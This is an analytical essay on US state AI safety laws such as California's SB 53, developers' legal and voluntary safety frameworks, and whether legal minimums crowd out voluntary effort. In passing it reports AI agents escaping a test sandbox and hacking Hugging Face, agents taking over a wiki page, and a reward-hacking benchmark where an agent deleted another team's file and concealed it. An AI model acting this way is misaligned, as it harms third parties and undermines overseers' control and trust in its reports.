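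Incident reports create a different problem, because a low number can mean either that a company is safe or that it isn't looking for incidents. Suppose two developers each have 10 incidents a year. One monitors closely and reports nine, while the other monitors poorly and reports one. If officials or journalists treat reports as failures, the careful developer appears nine times as dangerous and has a reason to monitor less. Nursing homes have a similar incentive to underreport, since some of their public ratings depend on figures they supply themselves. *Underreporting of Quality Measures and Associated Facility Characteristics and Racial Disparities* found substantial underreporting on at least some of these measures.

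False reassurance could also affect people outside the companies. If every developer files its framework on time, legislators and customers may wrongly conclude that the law has dealt with the problem. The nuclear industry's years without visible harm had this effect, and AI developers could go just as long without a catastrophe while the danger grew.

### Rules and principles for frontier AI

Legislators can reduce checklist compliance by writing principles instead of specific rules. For example, a law might require a developer's models to be safe and secure instead of requiring the developer to run a particular evaluation in a particular way. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) treats principles and rules as two ends of a spectrum. Specific rules give companies certainty and are easier to enforce, but they go out of date quickly and can lead to box-ticking.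 Principles adapt better to new dangers, but they leave companies unsure what the law requires and cost more to enforce.

They recommend starting mostly with principles and adding more specific rules later. Meanwhile, regulators and third parties would closely oversee how developers follow the principles, and the government would urgently build up its expertise. The advice assumes that the risks are poorly understood and change quickly, that developers are best placed to invent new safety practices, and that developers' interests don't match the public's. It also assumes that regulators know too little to write detailed rules but enough to judge whether a company's practices are adequate. If any of these assumptions is wrong, more specific rules may be better.

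The assumption about judging adequacy matters most for the state laws. They leave developers almost as much freedom as a principle would, but they don't clearly require anyone to judge whether a framework is good enough. Even the auditor in Illinois will mainly check whether a company followed its own framework. A principle needs close oversight to affect what developers do, so a state that adopts the flexibility without the oversight gets the weakness of both approaches.

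Nursing homes provide some evidence for specific rules. Chen and Dillender studied what happened after inspectors cited homes for violating any of 14 standards of care. Some citations led to lasting improvement in the care they covered, but those with less precise criteria and smaller fines did little. Chen and Dillender also found little sign that a citation improved or worsened care it didn't cover. That counts against the fear that specific rules always draw effort away from everything else, but it also means regulators can't expect a narrow rule to make a company more careful in general.

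A specific rule is therefore easiest to justify where experts already agree on what to do and an inspector can check that developers have done it. Protecting model weights from theft comes fairly close to meeting both conditions, since security specialists have long experience with access controls and can test them by trying to break in. Testing for deception meets them less well because researchers are still working out how to do it, and a law that required today's method could keep developers running a test that no longer works.

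New York's proposed minimum standards for frameworks would move the state toward rules. Yearly reviews would be much more frequent than is usual for international standards, but still slow for AI, because developers release several generations of models a year. Unless regulators had some freedom to look beyond the standards, developers would know for a year at a time what would go unchecked.

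## Laws that hold developers to their own published promises

Under the state AI laws, developers themselves write the requirements that are specific enough for officials to check. The main provision of California's SB 53, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The state can then penalize the developer for departing from it. Two companies with similar models can therefore have different legal duties. If one has promised to hire outside testers before each release and the other hasn't, only the first breaks the law by releasing a model without them.

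### What becomes binding

Under the penalty clause that Kodama and Chen quote, a large developer can be fined if it fails to publish or file a required document that complies with the act, makes a false or misleading statement, fails to report an incident, or fails to follow its own framework. The fine depends on how serious the violation is, up to $1 million. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains that the state attorney general enforces the act.

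A developer can change its framework at any time without anyone's approval, as long as it publishes any material change with a justification within 30 days. The act doesn't forbid changes that weaken protection or require the justification to be good. It also doesn't specify which version binds the developer between the change and its publication, so a developer might try to drop a promise on Monday, release a model on Tuesday and publish the change three weeks later. A court could well reject this, since the act requires developers to comply with a framework they have published.

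The ban on false statements has an exception, limited to what a company says, for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that honestly misreads its own framework may escape a penalty for saying it complied, but it has still failed to comply.

Outsiders will rarely see such a failure, because developers can black out parts of their published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, though they must describe what they removed and keep the full text for five years. Employees are better placed to notice. According to Kodama and Chen, the law protects California-based employees who report a reasonable suspicion that their employer has violated its published safety policy. Large developers must also give staff who assess or manage risk an anonymous way to raise concerns internally, with monthly updates on any investigation. But employees can recognize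 a violation only if the policy states clearly what the developer promised to do.

### One promise in two wordings

A developer that wants to promise outside testing could make a strict promise: "Before we release a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, two outside teams will each have 20 working days to test its safeguards." It could also make a loose one: "We may seek input from outside experts, where appropriate, before releasing high-risk models."

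Suppose a rival announces a launch, and executives want to release the model after 12 days of testing. Under the strict wording, the developer has to wait, risk a penalty, or change its framework and publish a justification. Under the loose wording, it can release the model without having to explain why. The strict promise therefore protects testing that the law never required. When Anthropic published its plan for complying with SB 53 in December 2025, it argued that the law "ensures these commitments can't be abandoned quietly later" as models improve or competition grows.

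The company's lawyers will also review the strict promise before the company publishes it, and they have good reason to recommend the loose version, even if the company intends to do all the testing. Under the strict promise, if one of the outside teams loses a day to a computer fault and tests for only 19 days, the developer has broken its framework, though its model is hardly more dangerous. A rival that adopted the loose wording complies even if it hires no outside testers.

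Higher penalties strengthen both effects. Suppose the strict promise is worth $3 million to the developer because it reassures customers, and the developer has a 10 percent chance of breaking it by accident. Later, a rival's launch unexpectedly makes cutting the testing short worth $20 million. In the table, the cost of a breach includes fines, lawsuits and bad publicity.

| Cost of a breach | Expected cost of an accidental breach | Does the developer make the promise? | Does it keep the promise when the rival launches? |
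| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $10 million | $1 million | Yes | No |
| $25 million | $2.5 million | Yes | Yes |
| $40 million | $4 million | No | There is no promise to keep |

The developer will make the promise and keep it only if a breach costs between $20 million and $30 million. If a breach costs less, the developer will break the promise, and if it costs more, the developer won't make the promise at all. California's fine for a single violation is far too small to matter much, so the pressure to keep promises or avoid making them comes mostly from the risk of reputational damage and other lawsuits.

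SB 53 does place some limits on vagueness. A framework has to describe how the developer approaches each of the ten required subjects, so one that merely listed them might not comply. It is unclear how much description is enough. *Trust but Verify*, by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, includes the level of detail among the choices California faces in implementing the law.

Reports on new models provide another check, because a large developer must disclose in them how far outside evaluators took part, whatever its framework promised. A company that hired no evaluators has to disclose that. A careful company with a loose framework can report that it tested for 20 days, without promising to do so again. A loosely worded framework therefore doesn't necessarily mean less safety work, but it leaves the company free to do less next time.

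### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first prominent allegation under SB 53 concerned the wording of a framework. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and rated it "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to classify dangerous capabilities. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had not put in place the extra safeguards the framework required at that level. Those safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

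OpenAI replied that it had complied, but also called its own wording "ambiguous". It read this wording as requiring the safeguards only if a model combined high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI judged that this model lacked such autonomy, though it relied on indirect tests and had no definitive way to measure autonomy. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, thought the wording was clear and that OpenAI hadn't followed its plan.

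The attorney general's office wouldn't confirm or deny an investigation, and no enforcement action over the model had become public by early December 2026. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the potential violation especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little.

Even if the ambiguity was an accident, it gave OpenAI a defense that precise wording would have ruled out, and other companies' lawyers will have noticed. The case could also discourage developers from rating their models cautiously. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex*, the company had no definitive evidence that the model reached the "high" threshold but treated it as if it did. That choice triggered the duties that the Midas Project then accused OpenAI of neglecting. The Midas Project would have had a weaker case if OpenAI had rated the model lower.

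### OpenAI's two documents

On May 28, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, designed to meet "baseline legal requirements". It is now the company's framework under SB 53 and its public summary of the framework that the EU's Code of Practice requires. The Preparedness Framework remains the basis of OpenAI's own approach, including practices that go beyond the law.

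| | Frontier Governance Framework | Preparedness Framework |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose | Explains how OpenAI meets its legal duties | Sets out OpenAI's own approach to the most serious risks |
| Models | Those that SB 53 or the EU's AI Act covers, which depends on training computation | No legal computation threshold |
| Risks | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; loss of control | Include biology, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement; may define catastrophic risk differently |
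| Thresholds | Three tiers for each risk except manipulation | Levels such as "high" |
| Commitments | No release if the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels | Extra safeguards for models rated "high" |
| Status under SB 53 | OpenAI's official framework | Voluntary |

The legal document is weaker in some ways, but it covers harmful manipulation, which isn't among California's catastrophic risks, and it describes thresholds concretely. For example, a model reaches the second biological tier if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI adds that it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule out that the model had.

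The commitments attached to those thresholds are softer. OpenAI promises not to release a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, but decides what is acceptable through "a holistic judgment". It "may solicit" the views of outside experts, much like the loose promise in the example above. Its approach to manipulation is "exploratory", as are most of its tiers for loss of control. Blaming SB 53 for this wording would require evidence that OpenAI would otherwise have promised more. Most developers' frameworks were already vague about important matters before the law took effect.

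The document's firmest statements are about security. OpenAI encrypts the weights of unreleased models, requires more than one person to approve access, and runs models in sandboxes (isolated computing environments) that restrict outgoing connections by default. Less than two months after the document appeared, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a sandbox and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

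Whether this broke the framework depends on what OpenAI had promised. OpenAI failed if it had promised to contain the models, but if it had promised only to have restrictions in place, it could answer that it had them and the agents found a way around them. The agents also ran partly on an unreleased model, and the framework's procedures for assessing and reducing risk apply to released models but to internal ones only "in some cases". A developer that writes its own duties can also limit them, though SB 53 requires every framework to address catastrophic risk from internal use. After the incident, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law's cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

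The second document also lets OpenAI argue, in a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, that the Preparedness Framework isn't its legal framework, whatever its wording means. That argument might not fully succeed, because OpenAI states that the two documents "together describe" its practices, and the legal document refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of how OpenAI decides on releases. A court could treat at least that appendix as part of the binding promise.

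### Anthropic's two documents

Anthropic made the same division before SB 53 took effect. On December 19, 2025, it became the first major AI company to detail how it would comply, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Its Frontier Compliance Framework is the legal document. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, published since 2023, remains voluntary and describes what the company thinks best practice should be, even where that exceeds or differs from the law.

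The compliance framework covers cyberattacks, the four kinds of weapons, and sabotage or loss of control by AI. It sets out tiers for evaluating capabilities and describes how Anthropic reduces risks, protects model weights and responds to incidents. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also covers catastrophic risks, but adds a safety roadmap, regular risk reports with outside review, and an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

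Outside review can slow a company down and embarrass it. SB 53 doesn't require Anthropic to use outside assessors. If Anthropic promised a particular kind of review only in its voluntary policy, it could drop the promise without having to justify the change to California.

Anthropic changes its voluntary policy often, issuing four versions between September 2023 and May 2025, then five between February and July 2026. Although it lists them in a public changelog, its argument that the law prevents developers from quietly backing away from their commitments applies fully only to the compliance framework.

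It is less clear how Google, Meta and xAI divide their promises between legal and voluntary documents. SB 53 allows developers to combine the two or keep them separate. If a developer uses a single document, the attorney general can enforce every promise in it. That makes the promises more reliable but also gives the developer more reason to make them less ambitious.

### Lawsuits under older laws

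The Hugging Face attack led to formal action, mostly under laws that long predate frontier AI. In an August letter (Iowa Department of Justice, 2026), 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records and stop tests that prompt its models to attempt advanced hacking. They wrote that OpenAI may have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy laws, among others.

California subpoenaed OpenAI on September 30 while monitoring the rest of the industry's compliance with state law, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the company on November 16. The department's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it was testing models under strict control while it "failed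 to comply with its own internal policies". OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

No court has yet tested these allegations. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports an OpenAI spokesperson's reply that the suit appeared to single the company out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. The spokesperson added that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards.

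The title page of the complaint cites California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, so a breach of SB 53 could still count as an unlawful practice in this case. The state is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant, while the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53 is $1 million. But the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and wants a court to order it to change its practices. Those remedies could matter far more to a company of OpenAI's size.

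Also in November, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which Public Citizen joined, seeks a court order rather than damages.

Laws against deception can apply to promises in any document, including a voluntary policy or a blog post. SB 53 also bans misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever the developer makes them. A company therefore risks breaking the law if its voluntary policy claims that it runs tests it doesn't run. But if it sincerely promised to run them and later changed its mind, it hasn't necessarily deceived anyone. A binding framework offers more protection because the company has to keep the promises in it until it openly changes them.

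### Whether the division weakens voluntary effort

A company can have innocent reasons to keep its voluntary policy separate from the document the law requires. The laws' definitions use thresholds, such as 50 deaths or 10²⁶ operations, that may not suit engineers deciding whether a model is dangerous. A voluntary policy also lets a company try a new kind of test in public before it knows whether the test works. If these experiments all became legal duties, companies might keep them private, and competitors and regulators would learn less from them.

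A less charitable reading is that the companies have moved their ambitious promises out of the attorney general's reach. They can comply fully with a modest legal document and weaken the voluntary one whenever competition makes it hard to keep. OpenAI published its legal framework less than four months after the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, which fits this reading. But the timing is weak evidence, because the EU began to enforce its rules about two months after OpenAI published the framework, and Anthropic had separated its documents before anyone accused a company of violating SB 53.

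Comparing the documents over several years would be more informative. If the division is mainly a legal precaution, practices that work well under the voluntary policy should gradually move into the legal framework. If companies are avoiding enforcement, the legal framework should stay close to the minimum, with specific promises removed or never added. A promise that a company removes from its legal framework but still honors in practice would be a mixed case, because the safety work would continue without legal protection.

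Either way, the division leaves much of the effort above the legal core roughly where it was before SB 53. The law gives companies little reason to abandon that effort and does little to stop them from doing so. The most revealing case would be a company that breaks a promise found only in its voluntary policy. If the company admits the lapse and corrects it, the policy still governs its behavior. If it answers that the policy was never binding, outsiders can rely only on the legal minimum.

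## What AI developers and deployers have done beyond the minimum

Since SB 53 took effect in January 2026, developers have added costly safeguards that no law requires. They have also dropped some safety work that no law requires, but they began doing so well before January and mostly blamed their competitors. If the legal minimum were becoming a maximum, they should have begun dropping this work around the time the law took effect.

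### Safety work that no law requires

| Practice | What developers have done | What the state laws require |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outside testing | OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gave outside testers models with safety filters removed | Large developers must disclose how far outside evaluators took part |
| Risk reports | Anthropic promises an overall assessment of its models' risks every three to six months | Summaries of risk assessments for each new model |
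| Safety research | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta run research teams | Nothing |
| Bug bounties | Anthropic and Meta, among others, pay outsiders who find flaws | Nothing |
| Delays | Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model; OpenAI paused some training | Nothing, unless the developer's legal framework promises it |

In February 2025, before the laws, OpenAI (2025) listed outside testing among its voluntary practices. The fullest account of how developers do this testing now is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for caution about advanced AI. The institute surveys developers and has outside experts grade them. OpenAI and Meta reported giving testers "helpful-only" models, which lack the usual training to refuse dangerous requests. This matters because a tester who gets only refusals can't tell what the model would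 do for someone who found a way around them.

The testers are less independent than an outside auditor would be. OpenAI's testers need its approval to publish what they found before a model's release, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have the final say over what goes into their reports. METR did publish a review of an OpenAI model, and stated that the company's redactions hadn't changed the review's conclusions. OpenAI also reported that outside tests of its model finished only after many of its staff had started using it. No company in the index had run a controlled trial of how much its flagship model helps people do harm.

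Anthropic's risk reports go beyond the law mainly in what they disclose to the public. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the reports' contents look broadly similar to the summaries that SB 53 already requires companies to send to the state. But Anthropic publishes its reports, with some redactions, and explains why it decided to go ahead with each model. No other frontier developer does this in a structured way.

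The US government ordered or requested some delays, so these aren't evidence of companies' own caution. In June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5, a successor to Mythos with more safeguards, days after its release. The administration also asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for a time, according to *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, a proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation.

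### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

The most expensive voluntary step came seven months after SB 53 took effect, when OpenAI suspended reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding it for success at tasks) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on August 18. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused any development over safety. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described the pause as possibly the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model's development because of its hacking ability.

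OpenAI also began to monitor far more of its internal work, using other AI systems to look for signs that a model was breaking into something or evading its safeguards. It estimates that this monitoring takes computing power equal to roughly 20 percent of what the monitored models use.

No state law required the pause, but OpenAI's voluntary *Preparedness Framework* did. Under that framework, a model that reaches the "critical" level needs adequate safeguards while still in development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. OpenAI decided on August 7 that its Astra model might have reached that level in cybersecurity, and confirmed it on September 1 in *Path to Astra*. Since OpenAI's official framework under SB 53 is a separate document, the company could probably have ignored the *Preparedness Framework* without breaking SB 53.

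Self-interest could also explain the safeguards. OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face the month before, which exposed OpenAI to lawsuits and demands for stricter rules. OpenAI told reporters that the safeguards weren't a direct reaction to that attack specifically, but in its own account it listed the attack as one of two developments behind the slowdown. The attack also revealed gaps in the earlier voluntary effort, because OpenAI hadn't been monitoring all the training and testing in which models could use tools. OpenAI was also only partly open about its agents' behavior. In early September, Fortune (2026) reported evidence that another group of them had taken over a German wiki page, which OpenAI hadn't disclosed.

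Still, the pause suggests that the company does not treat the legal minimum as enough. Anthropic has also paused its own highest-risk reinforcement learning.

### What developers dropped, and when

| Date | Change | Timing relative to SB 53 | Reason the company gave |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 2024 | OpenAI dissolved the team to which it had promised 20% of its computing power for research on controlling superhuman AI | 16 months before it became law | To integrate the work into its other research |
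| October 2024 | Anthropic widened a clause that let it lower its safeguards | 11 months before | Rivals might reach dangerous capabilities without equivalent safeguards |
| April 2025 | OpenAI stopped requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models and left room to adjust its requirements to rivals' behavior | Five months before | A sharper focus on the most important risks |
| February 2026 | Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause if it couldn't keep risks acceptable | Eight weeks after it took effect | Competition, ambiguous tests and too little regulation |

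SB 53 can't have caused the first change and is unlikely to have caused the next two. The EU's AI Act was already law by the second change, so its upcoming duties may have had an influence, but neither company gave them as a reason. In April 2025, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments" (Fortune, 2025). He also gave it credit for updating a framework that no law required it to update.

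The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened their pause pledges. It is harder to tell whether the laws influenced those changes, because both companies were revising their frameworks while legislators were writing the laws. Some other retreats have little to do with the frameworks or the laws. Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all reversed earlier bans on military use, which SB 53 doesn't address.

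That leaves Anthropic's February 2026 change as the best candidate for crowding out. Under the old policy, the company implied that it would stop training or releasing models if it couldn't make them safe enough. Anthropic (2026) said it changed the policy because its tests often couldn't show whether a model had passed a danger threshold, governments had acted slowly, and the strongest safeguards might be impossible for a single company. According to Semafor, one executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost quotes the company blaming "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

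Anthropic was therefore complaining that the law required too little of its rivals. If that is true, a stricter minimum would have made the pledge easier to keep. Anthropic's stated reasons can't settle whether the law led to the change, since a company that stopped keeping a pledge because the law let it would be unlikely to admit it. But competition is enough to explain the change, because SB 53 did not make pausing more expensive and Anthropic had been loosening the pledge since 2024.

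One detail does suggest that the law had some influence. Anthropic's new policy no longer covers radiological and nuclear weapons or mentions cyber operations, and the company hasn't explained why in the policy. Williams and Freund think Anthropic may have concluded that these risks are unlikely to lead to a catastrophe. But the company's legal framework covers them all, because SB 53 does, and Anthropic may have seen no need to cover them twice. In that case, the work on these risks continues under the legal framework.

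Anthropic also gave up less than it might seem. It lowered none of its existing safeguards, and it promised to try to match a competitor's better ones if they cost about the same. But it weakened its promise about future models. For example, Anthropic now recommends that the whole industry protect model weights against theft by foreign governments, but it no longer commits to doing so alone. In the earlier example of three developers, this looks more like the beginning of stagnation than a cut in staff. If Williams and Freund were right to doubt that Anthropic would ever pause, the loss is smaller still.

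Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have since endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, but only if the other leading companies, including those in China, do the same under terms that everyone can verify. They don't have to do anything unless the others agree. Still, their position is consistent with the view that competition, rather than legal minimums, keeps these companies from doing more.

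### How far apart the developers are

If a law's minimum became a maximum, developers' safety practices would become more alike. The AI Safety Index allows a rough check because its reviewers graded the same companies in December 2025 (Fortune, 2025), just before SB 53 took effect, and again in July 2026. The table shows the scores on a scale from 0 to 4.3.

| Developer | December 2025 | July 2026 | Score in July 2026 |
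| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |

The gap between OpenAI and Meta narrowed, as we would expect if companies were converging. But xAI fell further behind, and the gap between the best and worst of the five companies widened.

I would not build much on changes this small, a careful reader might say, and the index gives several reasons to agree.

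The institute had added two new measures and a new reviewer since December. xAI didn't answer the survey in 2026, so reviewers had less to give it credit for. Reviewers also grade against absolute standards, so a company whose models become more dangerous can get a worse grade for the same effort. They work mostly from public material, which shows almost nothing about, for example, what a company spends on protecting its model weights.

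Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic risk, and that several of the reviewers who grade the companies share its concerns. The French developer Mistral, which ranked last of the nine companies, objected that the index penalizes developers for publishing their models' weights. Mistral's low grade is also a poor test of the EU's law, since enforcement began two months after the institute stopped collecting evidence.

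Tests of the models themselves avoid some of these problems. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker that includes a test of reward hacking, in which an AI agent cheats to complete a task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) explains that each model goes through 25 scenarios, with five runs of every variant. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was using and didn't report it.

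The agents' cheating rates ranged from 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1 percent of runs and xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9 percent. These companies face the same state laws, but the laws haven't produced uniform behavior.

The spread doesn't measure how much each company invests in safety, though. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives rates of 8.0 and 18.6 percent for two newer Google models, so Google's models alone differ by more than 50 percentage points. Differences in the models' age, size and training must account for much of that. A company could also spend heavily on safety and still get a high rate, or spend little and get a low one because its training method happens to discourage cheating. Customers dislike agents that cheat, so even a company with no interest in catastrophic risk has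 a reason to reduce cheating.

There are also no results on the same test from before the laws. If the rates would have ranged from 0.2 to 90 percent without the laws, then the laws have narrowed the range, even though it is still wide. And no law sets a permitted rate of cheating, so none of these figures measures how far a developer has gone beyond a legal minimum.

### Why nobody can yet measure the laws' effect

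A difference-in-differences study would have almost no unregulated developers for comparison. Developers below California's revenue threshold are exempt from its heavier duties, but many of them fall under the EU's rules. Comparing places doesn't work either, because a developer sells the same model around the world, and its safety work for California also protects people in Texas and Japan.

Comparing dates doesn't help either, because the EU's, California's and New York's duties all begin within a year and a half of one another. The companies also knew the duties were coming and could adjust early. Over the same period, the models became much more capable, which changed how much safety work they needed. OpenAI, for instance, introduced new monitoring rules for Astra because of what the model could do, not because of a legal deadline.

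With so few companies, a single event can also hide a law's effect. Suppose the law leads each of five developers to give outside testers three fewer days than it otherwise would. One then has an embarrassing accident and adds 15 days. The average change is −3 + 15/5 = 0, so a study would find no effect.

The most basic gap is that no leading developer publishes what it spends on safety. The Future of Life Institute asked each company how many full-time technical staff its safety teams had. OpenAI and Anthropic named their teams but gave no numbers, and only the Chinese developer Z.ai gave a figure, "10+". Even a full set of headcounts would now be misleading, because AI agents do so much of the work. In mid-August, according to Fortune, OpenAI's research organization used 3.1 workdays of AI agent labor for every workday of human labor.

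A useful study would need quarterly figures for each developer, starting at least two years before the laws. These would cover spending on safety staff, computing power used for safety, the number of days outside testers had with each model, and the time between the end of training and release. The study would need the same figures, defined the same way, from developers that the laws cover lightly or not at all. Companies could probably reconstruct much of this from payroll and computing records and give it to a regulator or auditor in confidence. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic commit to minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals, which would create part of such a record.

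Researchers could also compare one company's spending on different risks. If spending to reduce biological weapons risks, which the laws cover, rose after 2025 while spending to reduce users' emotional dependence on chatbots, which SB 53 doesn't cover, fell by the same amount, that would suggest diversion. If spending on emotional dependence fell and no other safety spending rose, that would look more like crowding out. Researchers wouldn't need unregulated companies for this comparison, but they would need spending data broken down by risk.

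### New York City's hiring-audit law

There are far more deployers than frontier developers, so researchers can at least count what deployers do. New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. An employer that relies heavily on software to screen candidates must have the software independently audited for race and sex bias every year, publish a summary, and notify applicants. The audit compares how often the software selects people from different groups. If it selects 40 percent of men and 30 percent of women, the ratio is 0.75, which is below the 0.8 that American regulators often use as a warning sign. But the law doesn't forbid the employer from continuing to use the software.

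For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Fewer than one employer in 20 had visibly done what the law describes.

The other employers weren't necessarily breaking the law. It applies only if the software substantially assists or replaces human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. Outsiders can't tell whether an employer that publishes nothing uses no such software, has decided that its recruiters make the real decisions, or is ignoring the law. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, perhaps because employers with worse results found a reason not to publish.

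Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* and reached a similar conclusion. Lobbying had narrowed the definition of the software so much that most companies considered theirs exempt, and auditors struggled to get data from employers and vendors.

Enforcement was weak too. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city department in charge. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance. The state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department relied mostly on complaints and had received only two in about two years.

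This law didn't hold most employers to a minimum, so it didn't become a maximum. It may still have affected the careful ones. Some vendors, including HireVue and Pymetrics, had commissioned audits of their hiring software before the city required any, and an audit can cover disability or age, which the city's law leaves out. If vendors have since narrowed their audits to race and sex, the law may have crowded out broader ones, but none of this research measured that. The city's experience suggests that a deployer can often avoid a weak duty altogether, which is cheaper than doing the minimum.

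### Waymo

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, is close to the opposite case. By its own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, its cars were in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

American law sets no crash rate that a driverless car must achieve, so the 82 percent isn't a margin above a legal minimum. Federal standards cover equipment such as brakes and airbags. But California requires permits, and can restrict or withdraw them when it judges a company's cars unsafe. Waymo therefore faces the kind of uncertainty that kept the paper mills far below their pollution limits, and the penalty it risks is much larger.

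Waymo saw its rival Cruise face that penalty. In October 2023, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian who had been thrown into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits that month, and General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding the robotaxi business a little over a year later. On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo from freeways after several of its cars drove into a construction closure. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, which went well beyond the state's order.

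Other pressures also push Waymo toward safety. It builds the driving software and runs the cars, so it has no partner to leave safety work to, and an injured person knows whom to sue. Crashes are frequent enough to count and visible enough to make the news, so passengers, insurers and officials can judge Waymo's safety record. Safe driving is also most of what the company sells, so frequent crashes would drive customers away even if no regulator existed.

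Alphabet, which owns Waymo, also owns Google DeepMind, which got a C from the Future of Life Institute and made the model that cheated most in Gray Swan's test. Crash rates and cheating rates aren't comparable, but the common owner makes it less likely that corporate culture alone explains Waymo's record. The two businesses also face different pressures. Chatbot users notice ordinary mistakes and complain about them, much as passengers would. But nobody can compile a yearly rate of AI catastrophes as they can for crashes, and no California official can withdraw a frontier developer's permit, because SB 53 doesn't require one.

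## How a minimum can be designed to leave firms reasons to exceed it

Waymo and the paper mills do much better than the law requires, partly because officials can punish them for a bad month. The state AI laws give developers little reason of that kind to do the same. Legislatures could give them more reason to exceed a minimum by changing where it applies, how it rises, how it is worded, and what a company gains by exceeding it.

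### Where the minimum applies

In the model by Laufer and colleagues, a weak minimum that applied only to deployers let the developer stop investing in safety, and adding a small minimum for the developer restored that investment. Covering both companies keeps the minimum from becoming a de facto maximum in this way. The evidence is only theoretical, and the problem never arises in Tsoy's model. Adding a minimum for a handful of frontier developers costs little, but checking deployers means inspecting many thousands of businesses.

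The level of the minimum matters too, because a low one can lead people who would have done more to do less. In the experiment by Kocher and colleagues, generous participants gave noticeably less under a minimum of 2 tokens but hardly less under a minimum of 7. A high minimum also leaves less voluntary effort to lose. But it can drive weaker firms out of the market, as state child-care standards did, and it may cost a small developer more than its models' risks justify.

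The FRONTIER Act deals with this by setting three levels of requirements, which leave the least room to weaken safeguards to the companies that would probably do the most harm by weakening them. Every frontier developer would report on new models and serious incidents. A developer that had spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, with revenue above $50 million, would also need a safety framework and a yearly compliance audit. A developer with more than $10 billion in spending and $5 billion in revenue would need a licensed outside verifier to judge, at least every six months, whether its safeguards are good enough.

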